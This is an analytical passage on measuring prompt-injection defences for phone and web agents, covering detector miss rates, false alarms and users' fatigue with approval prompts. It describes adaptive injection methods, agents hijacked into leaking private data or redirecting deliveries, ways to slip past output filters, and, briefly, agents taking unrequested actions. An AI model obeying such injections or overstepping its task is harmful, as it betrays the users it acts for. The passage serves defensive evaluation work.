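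Real attackers may also have less feedback than those in the studies. Chen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on web agents, resetting the environment before every attempt and having a model review the agent's run to work out why an injection had failed. Damianakis and Psounis note that an attacker seldom knows the system under attack, and they gave their program an advantage by telling it the user's task. The argument that real attackers know less is stronger for a company's private agent than for a phone assistant that anyone can buy. It may still partly apply to the phone assistant, because a victim's account has different apps, contacts and past orders from the attacker's.

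### Stacking detectors

Operators can run several detectors and act if any of them flags the content. If detector A misses a share *m*_A of injections, the share that both A and B miss is

*m*_A × P(B misses | A misses).

Suppose two detectors each miss 15% of injections. If their misses are independent, only 2.25% of injections get past both. If they miss the same injections, 15% still get through, and the second detector adds only false alarms. Detectors trained on similar public data are likely to share many of their misses.

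Even the 2.25% figure applies only to a static set of injections. An adaptive attacker searches for injections that both detectors miss, and needs only one that also works on the agent. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Zhan and colleagues attacked defences one at a time and left combinations as an open question.

Stacking defenses should help more when the layers use different evidence. A procedural notice may get past any number of text classifiers, but a check that compares the delivery address with the user's request doesn't use the notice's text. Shi and colleagues found a benefit from combining different methods, although neither was a detector. The best adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time. A warning in the prompt against revealing private information limited the same kind of attack to 10.8% on Gemini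 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Such a warning could also stop an agent from sharing information the user wanted it to share.

### A fixed check on the output

One simple defence stopped every attack in an adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot three secrets, including an access token, and had an attacking model try to extract them over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

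Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed. The first to fail was an input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, which let through a serious leak in round 39. The only defence that worked on its own was a fixed rule in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's confidential instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it also describes six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so the exact number of attacks is unclear.

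The goal was very narrow. The attacker was the chatbot's own user, not a stranger writing in content that an agent reads, and the defender knew exactly which strings to protect. The rule and the scoring program also worked in almost the same way, by searching replies for verbatim text. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have got past the rule, and the scoring program wouldn't have counted it as a leak. The result shows that no attack could make the rule allow an exception, but information may still have escaped in other forms.

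A phone maker could use the same kind of rule to block any outgoing message that contains a bank's one-time code, but an attacker could evade it by having the agent write the digits as words. A rule for delivery addresses would be harder to evade this way. It could hold any order going to an address the user hadn't saved or approved, however persuasive the review, and the attacker couldn't disguise the address because the courier has to be able to read it.

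## How should missed attacks be measured?

An agent can't obey an injection in a review it never opens. A test that counts only harmful outcomes will record such a run as safe, even though the run tested neither the agent nor its detector. Jin and colleagues built their program MobileProbe partly to prevent this error on phones.

Jin and colleagues' benchmark has 83 attack cases in 12 apps. The injection is ordinary text in 44 cases and a fake dialog in 39. The attacker wants private information in 27 cases, an unauthorised change or message in 28, and the failure of the user's task in 28. They tried the attacks on three agents. The first was Gemini-3.1-Pro working from screenshots. The second paired the same model with a smaller one, UI-Ins, which locates buttons and carries out the actions. The third was GUI-Owl, an open model small enough to run on a phone.

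### Injections the agent never sees

Earlier phone benchmarks put each injection at a fixed point in a task. To imitate them, a person with a background in security research did each task and chose where to put the injection. The injection never appeared in 13.3% of cases for Gemini, 12.0% for Gemini with UI-Ins and 22.9% for GUI-Owl. GUI-Owl is the weakest navigator and strays from the expected route most often, so counting unseen injections as failed attacks would have overstated its resistance to attack the most.

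MobileProbe chooses where to put the injection based on the agent's route. It records the agent doing the task with no attack and marks the pages where a stranger's content could appear. A language model scores each of these pages on how closely it relates to the attacker's goal, how much depends on the agent's next action, and how close the agent's reasoning is to what the attacker wants. MobileProbe then puts the injection on the highest-scoring page. This cut the share of injections the agent never saw to 4.8%, 3.6% and 6.0%. Some still went unseen because an agent doesn't always take the same route twice.

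The expert's judgement wasn't the main problem, because 10.8% to 15.7% of injections still went unseen when Jin and colleagues put them in places MobileProbe had picked from a different agent's route.

None of these figures estimates how often a real user's agent would encounter an injection. Jin and colleagues kept a text case only if the agent's normal route included a page where a stranger could write, and they put an injection there every time.

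### Fixed and adapted wording

The table shows how often each way of writing the injection achieved the attacker's goal.

| Source of the injection | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates from earlier phone benchmarks | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One draft by a language model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Genesis, adapted from web agents | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.4% |
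| PAIR, adapted from chatbots | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

All five methods used the places that MobileProbe had chosen, so exposure doesn't explain the differences between them. Genesis, PAIR and MobileProbe each had up to 15 live trials per case and revised the injection after each failure. On Gemini, MobileProbe needed 7.9 trials on average. Its success rate on Gemini was 28.5% without the revisions, so most of its advantage came from them.

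The fixed templates also gave a misleading comparison between agents. They made GUI-Owl look about five times as vulnerable as Gemini, but the two were equally vulnerable to MobileProbe.

These are success rates against agents, not miss rates for detectors. Jin and colleagues didn't test separate detectors, which might have flagged many of the injections that worked. Ten people rated 20 of the successful attacks on a five-point scale, and gave higher marks for how authentic the content looked (4.3 for text and 4.7 for dialogs) than for how reasonable the requested action was (3.2 and 3.4). That is a small reason to expect more from detectors that examine the requested action.

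### What counts as a successful attack

In the text cases, a program inspects the emulated phone after the run, for instance to see whether the agent sent a message containing private information to the attacker's address. A language model also judges the run, so an agent that follows the injection but lacks the skill to finish the attack can still count as hijacked. This is a sensible way to measure how easily an agent can be misled, but it counts some runs that caused no harm. For fake dialogs, an attack counts as successful if the agent merely taps "Accept".

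When the attacker wants the user's task to fail, the program checks whether the task failed. Even with no attack, Gemini completed only 54.6% of tasks, so a tester also needs to run the same task without the injection to tell how many failures the injection caused.

A completed task is not evidence of safety either. Jin and colleagues examined successful attacks that took information or made an unauthorised change during tasks the agent could normally finish. The agent still completed the user's task after 68.1% of these attacks on Gemini, 65.4% on Gemini with UI-Ins and 46.4% on GUI-Owl.

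Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition of harm for the runs that train and test MobileGrail, their on-device guard. They kept a run as unsafe only if an action had an effect beyond what the user had authorised, and they recorded the step that caused it so that testers can tell whether a flag came in time. They also paired each unsafe run with one in which the same operation is harmless, either because the user has authorised it or because the content is permissible. A guard that blocks every address change, for example, would stop the unsafe run but wrongly block the harmless one too.

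Zhang and colleagues found that their agents resisted most attacks when left alone, which would have produced few unsafe runs. They therefore gave the agents a plan for carrying out each attack, which the agents could follow or ignore. This is a reasonable way to collect hijacked runs for testing a guard, but the share of runs that end in harm no longer measures how often an agent would obey an injection without that plan.

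### What a detector test should report

A detector test can borrow three things from MobileProbe: a record of whether the injection appeared, a place chosen from the agent's own route, and a check of what happened on the phone. The tester can then report three separate quantities:

- **Exposure, *e*:** the share of planted injections that reach the agent's input.
- **Misses given exposure, *m*:** the share of those that the detector passes.
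- **Harm given a miss, *h*:** the share of passed injections that cause the harm the attacker wanted.

Adding exposure to the earlier formula for attack success gives the share of planted injections that end in harm:

P(harm) = *e* × *m* × *h*.

Suppose a test plants 83 injections and the agent sees 64 of them. The detector flags 48 and misses 16, and the agent carries out 8 of those it missed. So *e* is 77%, *m* is 25%, *h* is 50%, and 9.6% of the planted injections cause harm. An agent that navigates less well, with the same *m* and *h*, might see only 40 of the 83 and carry out 5. The harm rate would fall to 6.0%, making the phone look safer only because the agent saw fewer injections.

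Anthropic avoided this problem in a 2025 browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 by calculating the attack success rate only over the injections each model encountered. Testers should also publish how often each model encountered an injection, because that matters for estimating harm to real users.

If a detector stops the task on a harmless product page, the agent never reaches the review containing the injection. The tester should count that as a false alarm and an unseen injection, not as a detected attack. If the detector is meant to prevent attacks, a flag raised after the agent has sent the message should count as a miss.

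Misses also matter more when the agent would obey the injection. A detector could catch 95% of a test set but miss the few injections that the agent obeys. Testers could first run every injection without the detector to find the ones that work, then report the miss rate for those separately.

MobileProbe would also need to change how it displays injections. It uses a monitoring program and privileged access to the emulator to draw the hostile text over the app's page. That is adequate for an agent working from screenshots. But a detector that compares the screenshot with the accessibility tree might catch the overlay through a mismatch that a genuine review would not produce. A detector test should store the text in the app as a real post or message.

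### Success over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt gets past the detector and causes harm. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*S*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A detector that looks strong against a single attempt may therefore offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

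Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an injection always works in 2% of situations and never works in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but 50 attempts in a randomly chosen situation also succeed only 2% of the time. In general, if the chance of success *P* varies between situations and stays fixed within each, then

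average of (1 − *P*)^*k* ≥ (1 − average of *P*)^*k*,

so applying the formula to the average rate overstates the share of situations that an attacker can eventually break.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, shows how large this effect can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

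An older result shows the same pattern on a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

Adaptation has the opposite effect because it makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but an operator who notices the failures may cut the attempts short. No formula based on one average accounts for all of this, so a tester should run whole sequences of attempts and publish the measured *S*(*k*) at several values of *k*, such as 1, 10 and 100. The tester should also describe the attacker, since 15 attempts could mean 15 draws from a fixed list or 15 revisions based on feedback, which test different things.

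### What can a test with no misses prove?

Suppose a detector catches all *n* injections in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero misses in 83 trials rules out only miss rates above about 3.6%. A detector that misses one injection in 30 would still have a 6% chance of catching all 83. It takes about 300 trials without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

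Injections that the agent never saw don't count towards *n*. If 19 of the 83 had gone unseen, as they did for GUI-Owl with fixed placement, the limit would rise to 4.7%.

Testers also should not count repeated attempts at the same task as separate evidence. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But attempts in one environment share a page and a task, and the 14-scenario result shows how strongly outcomes can cluster. Counting environments is safer, and gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar environments that the same attackers could break within ten attempts.

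This bound accounts for sampling error, but not for an attacker who tries something the test didn't include. The calculation treats each injection δ as a random draw from a fixed pool *D*. If *m*(δ) is the chance that the detector misses δ, the test estimates the average of *m*(δ) over *D*. An attacker looks for an injection with a high *m*(δ) that the agent will also obey, and may look outside *D*. The attacker needs only one wording that gets through, and if one in a million does, a random test of 3,000 will almost certainly find no misses.

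MobileProbe's fake dialogs succeeded against Gemini 88.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% for dialogs made from fixed templates. Testing thousands more of the same templates would have made the 2.6% estimate more precise, but no better as a guide to what an adaptive attacker could do.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made the same point about 6,000 failed attacks on an agent. If the attacks were independent, the formula would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

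A tester can apply the bound to adaptive attacks by treating each complete search, with all its attempts, as one trial. If 300 separate searches all failed, the success rate for that kind of search would probably be below 1%. This bound would apply only to that attacker, with that budget and amount of feedback. The same attacker should also try the agent with the detector switched off, because if it fails there too, the test provides little evidence about the detector.

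### Testing on unfamiliar attacks

A tester can't sample future attacks, but can check how well a detector catches attacks unlike its training data. Randomly splitting a collection into training and test sets doesn't check this, because variants of the same attack end up in both. The problem is worse for injections generated by a search. MobileProbe keeps the three best injections at each stage, writes two new versions of each, and saves what worked for use in later cases, so a random split would test the detector on close variants of injections it was trained on.

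The remedy is to test a detector on whole families of injections that were left out of its training. A family is an original injection plus its rewordings and translations or, more broadly, every injection that uses the same method. MobileProbe's categories could be a starting point. Its five strategies are suggesting a more efficient way to work, creating urgency, impersonating an authority, supplying false premises, and appealing to what other people do. It also has four styles, which range from a plain statement to an imitation of a system notice. A developer could train a detector without any false-premise injections, test it only on those, and then do the same for each of the other strategies. The worst of the five results would matter as much as the average, since an attacker can choose the strategy.

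The developer also needs to hold out formats and apps. It could train the detector on posts and messages and test it on dialogs. It could also leave each of the 12 apps out of training in turn and test on that app. Holding out one thing at a time shows whether an unfamiliar strategy, format or app causes the misses. A further test could combine all three, as a real attack might. The developer has to set the detector's threshold before seeing any results on the held-out attacks.

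Each held-out group also needs harmless screens from the same app and in the same format. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging everything unfamiliar, much as Akhi's classifier came to flag almost anything encoded. The next section discusses how many harmless screens the test needs.

The tester can also check the detector against attacks that first appeared after both the detector and the language model it is built on were trained. Because people republish old attacks, the tester should also search the training data for near copies. Once developers have used this test set to choose between versions of a detector, they need a new one.

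Some developers already test models against attackers that weren't used in training, or build new tests after training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It warns that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

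The attacker also needs testing on unfamiliar material. OpenAI evaluated GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An attacker with this record provides a more meaningful test of a model than one nobody has checked.

### What developers disclose

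Anthropic and OpenAI both now publish injection results by number of attempts, but their results can't be compared directly. Both use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which draws on a public competition with more than 272,000 attempts. Gray Swan asked participants to hijack agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses 1,130 attacks from this source across 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. The chance of a successful attack was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round, and reports a rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its model without added safeguards and OpenAI tested with them on, which would normally favour OpenAI. But the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's,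 so part of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from OpenAI's test being harder.

These attacks are also static, and participants wrote them against earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges a related bias, saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because the competition included that model as a target.

Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting indirect injections in 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra against injections and to test it, and the card doesn't describe a held-out attacker for this test, though it does for jailbreaks. Because the figure is an average across queries, it doesn't show whether the remaining failures are spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few.

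Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table gives its results for Opus 5 with extended thinking.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
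| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The kind of attacker varies between the rows. For coding, Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had developed against earlier models. For screen operation, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. For browser use, professional attackers wrote the injections, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model would always encounter them, so the low rates can't be the result of injections failing to reach the model.

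The safeguards in the coding and screen tests are content classifiers. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocks dangerous actions. The table is one of the few published measurements of detectors under adaptive attack, but it doesn't give their miss rates, because the model itself resisted nearly every attack. In the coding test, about a third as many attempts succeeded with the classifier on as with it off. If the attacker sent the same injections both times, the classifier missed about a third of those that would have worked without it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the injections were the same. This estimate is uncertain, especially since the number of broken coding scenarios for another model, Claude Mythos 5, rose from 8 to 11 with the classifier on.

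Other companies have disclosed less. When VentureBeat compared system cards in mid-2026, Google's and Meta's contained no attack success rate for injection, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had only a single robustness score of 0.963. OpenAI's figures for Astra are a clear improvement in disclosure.

None of these cards includes a test of a phone agent. The closest match is Anthropic's screen-operation test, where results have improved quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers broke through Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. But a result of one broken scenario out of 14 comes from a small sample. Even if the 14 were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share this attacker could break would run from 0.2% to 34%.

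## How many false alarms can a phone agent afford?

A detector that misses few attacks may still be unusable if it keeps stopping harmless tasks. Even a false-positive rate that looks small in a test can cause this, because a phone agent reads hundreds of screens a day and nearly all of them are harmless.

### One day of tasks

As an illustration, suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day and each task takes 15 screens. The detector checks 300 screens, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces three false alarms a day. If the errors are independent and every alarm interrupts the task, the share of harmless tasks interrupted is

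1 − (1 − *f*)^15,

where *f* is the false-positive rate per screen. At 1%, that comes to 14% of tasks, or nearly three a day. Holding interruptions to 1% of tasks requires

*f* = 1 − 0.99^(1/15) ≈ 0.067%,

which gives the user one false alarm every five days.

| False-positive rate per screen | False alarms a day | Tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 17.4 | 59% |
| 1% | 3 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.5% |
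| 0.067% | 0.2 | 1% |

The first row uses BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate on the accessibility trees of clean web pages. The 1% target is a judgement about what users will tolerate, and longer tasks make it harder to meet. At 0.067% per screen, a 40-screen task has a 2.6% chance of interruption.

False alarms tend to cluster, because screens in one task share an app and a layout. In Liu's test, PIGuard's false alarms blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. If the false alarms had been independent, with the same rate per output, and every task had the average 3.5 outputs, they would have blocked about 71%. Differences in task length explain part of that gap, but clustering probably explains some of it. With clustering, fewer tasks trigger false alarms, but the same tasks trigger them repeatedly. If a bank's payment page always triggers the detector, someone who pays a bill every evening gets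 a false alarm every evening, even when the average rate across all apps is within the target.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, meaning how common injections are among the screens the detector inspects. Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(injection | alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

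Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 80% of injections with 1% false positives. Then

P(injection | alarm) = 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.8%.

The user in the example gets through 10,000 screens in about 33 days. In that time the detector raises about 100 false alarms and has an 80% chance of flagging the one real injection. Catching every injection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.067% would raise that share to 11%, if the detector still caught 80% of injections.

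*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is evidence of an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the network's single security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two genuine ones. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, repeats the argument and concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems. Axelsson acknowledged that the traffic figures were assumptions, but the arithmetic holds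 wherever attacks are rare.

### How common are injections?

Nobody has published a rate for phone screens, so the one in 10,000 above is a guess. The closest measurements come from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, partly by hand, it confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. More than half of the matching pages were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

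Most of these injections came from the sites' own operators, and many were meant to disrupt AI systems that collect web pages. Only 127 pages had an injection in a user's comment or post, as in the charger review. Another 2,058 had one in material that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements.

The web figure could be too high or too low for phones. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found, including some from other sources, were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent working from screenshots wouldn't see them. But a phrase search misses politely worded injections like the charger review, and the archive counts a popular product page once, however many agents read it. The archive also doesn't cover private messages.

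Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 that most of the text found by a simple search was harmless. After filtering the matches with Gemini and human reviewers, it found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most looked like experiments or pranks. Google gave no overall rate, and the archive leaves out most social media. The pages flagged by Perplexity's browser agent don't give a rate either, because they exclude attacks that its filters missed.

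The table shows how much this uncertainty matters, again assuming that the detector catches 80% of injections.

| Injections among screens | Real alarms at 1% false positives | Real alarms at 0.067% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 54% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 8 in a million (the web figure) | 0.06% | 0.9% |

The share of alarms that are real varies more than fifty-fold down each column, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the user sees three false alarms a day whether injections are common or very rare. A phone maker can therefore set a limit on interruptions without knowing the base rate of injections.

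Checking fewer screens would also reduce false alarms. If only three of a task's 15 screens can show text written by strangers and the detector checks just those, a 1% false-positive rate interrupts 3% of tasks instead of 14%. The system would have to identify those screens, and the detector would miss a fake dialog on any other screen.

### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Researchers often report a detector's performance at a false-positive rate far above 0.067%. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues argued in *PromptShield* (2025) that the base-rate problem makes such results a poor guide to real use. They proposed first choosing a tolerable false-positive rate, then setting the threshold to match and measuring how many attacks the detector catches.

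PromptShield tested existing detectors and its own detector of the same name on about 24,000 prompts. Meta had reported that its first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but it caught 12.8% in this test.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion weights | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 1 billion weights | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
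| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The target false alarm rate for phones, 0.067%, lies between the last two columns. At that rate, even the largest detector, with a nearly perfect AUROC, would have caught between 48% and 65% of the attacks. The smaller version, which would fit more easily on a phone, would have caught less than a third. Prompt Guard also has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, although InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

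PromptShield had an advantage over the other detectors because its makers trained it on one half of their benchmark and tested all the detectors on the other half. The two halves use different source texts and phrases but share several attack templates. Jacob and colleagues also set every threshold on the test data, which they say in retrospect was a mistake. The test left out tool calls and algorithmically optimised attacks, so a phone agent's detector would face harder conditions.

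Results at a fixed false-positive rate also depend on which harmless texts the tester uses. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared a range of detectors on three collections unlike their training data, and a different detector had the best F1 score on each. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool built on ProtectAI v2, caught 33.3% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate on a standard injection benchmark. On a collection whose harmless prompts came from NotInject, it caught 0.3% at the same rate and none at 1%. The attacks in the two collections also differed, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

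A detector trained from the Microsoft model that Akhi used showed the opposite pattern, catching 9.8% of attacks on the standard benchmark and 35.2% on the NotInject collection at a 1% false positive rate. The NotInject figure varied widely across three training runs. Another model caught only 10% of attacks on the standard benchmark at the same false positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.84.

The low detection rates at 1% are more likely to come from some harmless prompts scoring as high as most of the attacks than from poor calibration, which Akinrele and Gowda suspect. Poor calibration means that the detectors' scores don't match the true probability of an attack. It can explain why a threshold chosen on one collection works badly on another. It can't explain the low detection rates, because the researchers read those directly off each detector's curve, and rescaling the scores without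 changing their order wouldn't change the curve.

### How many harmless screens does a test need?

Small test sets can't measure false-positive rates this low. The NotInject collection has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate is about three false alarms. PromptShield's result at 0.05% is based on at most a dozen false alarms.

The zero-failure bound for missed attacks also applies to harmless screens. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.067%, a tester needs about 3/0.00067, or 4,500, harmless screens with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the tester needs about 7,100 screens, and with two, about 9,400.

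A detector that only just meets the target would pass this test 5% of the time, because passing requires getting through 4,500 screens without a false alarm. One with half the permitted false alarm rate would pass 22% of the time. A phone maker that wants a good detector to pass therefore needs a larger test that allows a few false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the screens are independent, but 15 screens from one task resemble each other. A common approximation divides the number of screens by

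1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of screens per task and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same task. If ρ were 0.2, an invented value, 4,500 screens in tasks of 15 would be worth only about 1,200 independent ones. A test without a false alarm would then show only that the rate is below 0.25%.

Counting whole tasks avoids estimating ρ. The 4,500 screens make up 300 tasks. If those tasks were independent and none were interrupted, they would show that the detector interrupts fewer than 1% of such tasks, which was the original aim. But tasks from one person aren't independent either. The user in the example completes 300 tasks in 15 days, probably in the same few apps and with the same contacts, language and text size. One task from each of 300 users would be much better evidence.

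A detector could still fail on a particular app. If the tester divided 4,500 screens evenly among the 114 apps on Gemini's list, each app would have about 39. Finding no false alarms in 39 screens would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 7%.

### Blocking, asking and logging

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. At 1% false positives, a system that stops the task leaves the user in the example to finish nearly three tasks a day by hand. A system that checks with the user asks three needless questions a day. A system that only logs the alarm interrupts nothing, but it adds about 90 false entries a month to the log, and someone has to find the real one among them.

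Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *c* the cost of a needless interruption, *L* the average loss from an injection if nobody intervenes, and *r* the chance that the interruption prevents the loss. Interrupting is worthwhile when

*qrL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

If one screen in 10,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean screens raises 125 false alarms for every real one. Even if every real alarm stopped an attack, the detector would be worth using only if the average attack did more than 125 times as much harm as an interruption. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.067% of clean screens and still caught 80% of injections, that threshold would fall to about eight times.

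For coding agents, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a weight of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should never run. With a loss *L* of 50, interrupting would not be worthwhile at a false-positive rate of 1% but would be at 0.067%. Turan chose these weights, and a phone maker might reasonably consider a drained bank account far worse than 50 false alarms. It should also reduce *L* to account for injections that the agent would have ignored anyway.

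Blocking has the highest *c*, because a false alarm stops the user's whole task, but it also has the highest *r*. Logging has a *c* near zero but prevents almost nothing. It can still be adequate if the user can undo the action in time.

Asking the user takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions spent 142 seconds doing so, about eight seconds per decision. At that rate, three false alarms a day would take less than half a minute. But *r* then depends on whether the user reads the question, and that may change as the questions accumulate.

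### Clicking through warnings

Axelsson predicted that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. Studies of AI agents now provide some evidence for this, mostly from coding.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If phone users caught real attacks at the 13.6% rate, an attack would have to do about 900 times as much harm as an interruption, up from 125 times, to justify asking the user at a 1% false positive rate.

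Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and people who click quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt more often. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, its customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan is probably easier to judge than a command, which suggests people will still scrutinise a question they understand.

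The change can also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

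Yan's study is closer to phone use. Its 113 participants didn't work in software, and they supervised a simulated agent that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though none were caused by an injection. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For a second group, an automated reviewer handled eight routine actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9%, so fewer questions didn't make people noticeably more careful. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to show how people respond after weeks of prompts.

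People were much more likely to approve an action that seemed useful. Of the people asked about every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let the agent read their recent bank transactions. If an injection presented a new address as a necessary step in a delivery, people would probably treat it more like the airport call.

Some users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Requiring approval often meant hundreds of prompts per session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies "always allow" as the most common way to reduce prompts and the worst for long-term security, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do.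 A phone user who chose "always allow" after several false alarms in a shopping app would get no warning when the agent reached the charger review.

None of these studies tested a few warnings a day over months of phone use, so they don't establish how many a user can tolerate. Turan modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of decisions and then becomes steadily less so. When that number was 25, a reviewer who checked every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The difference follows from the assumed fatigue, and the actions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't predict what real users would do.

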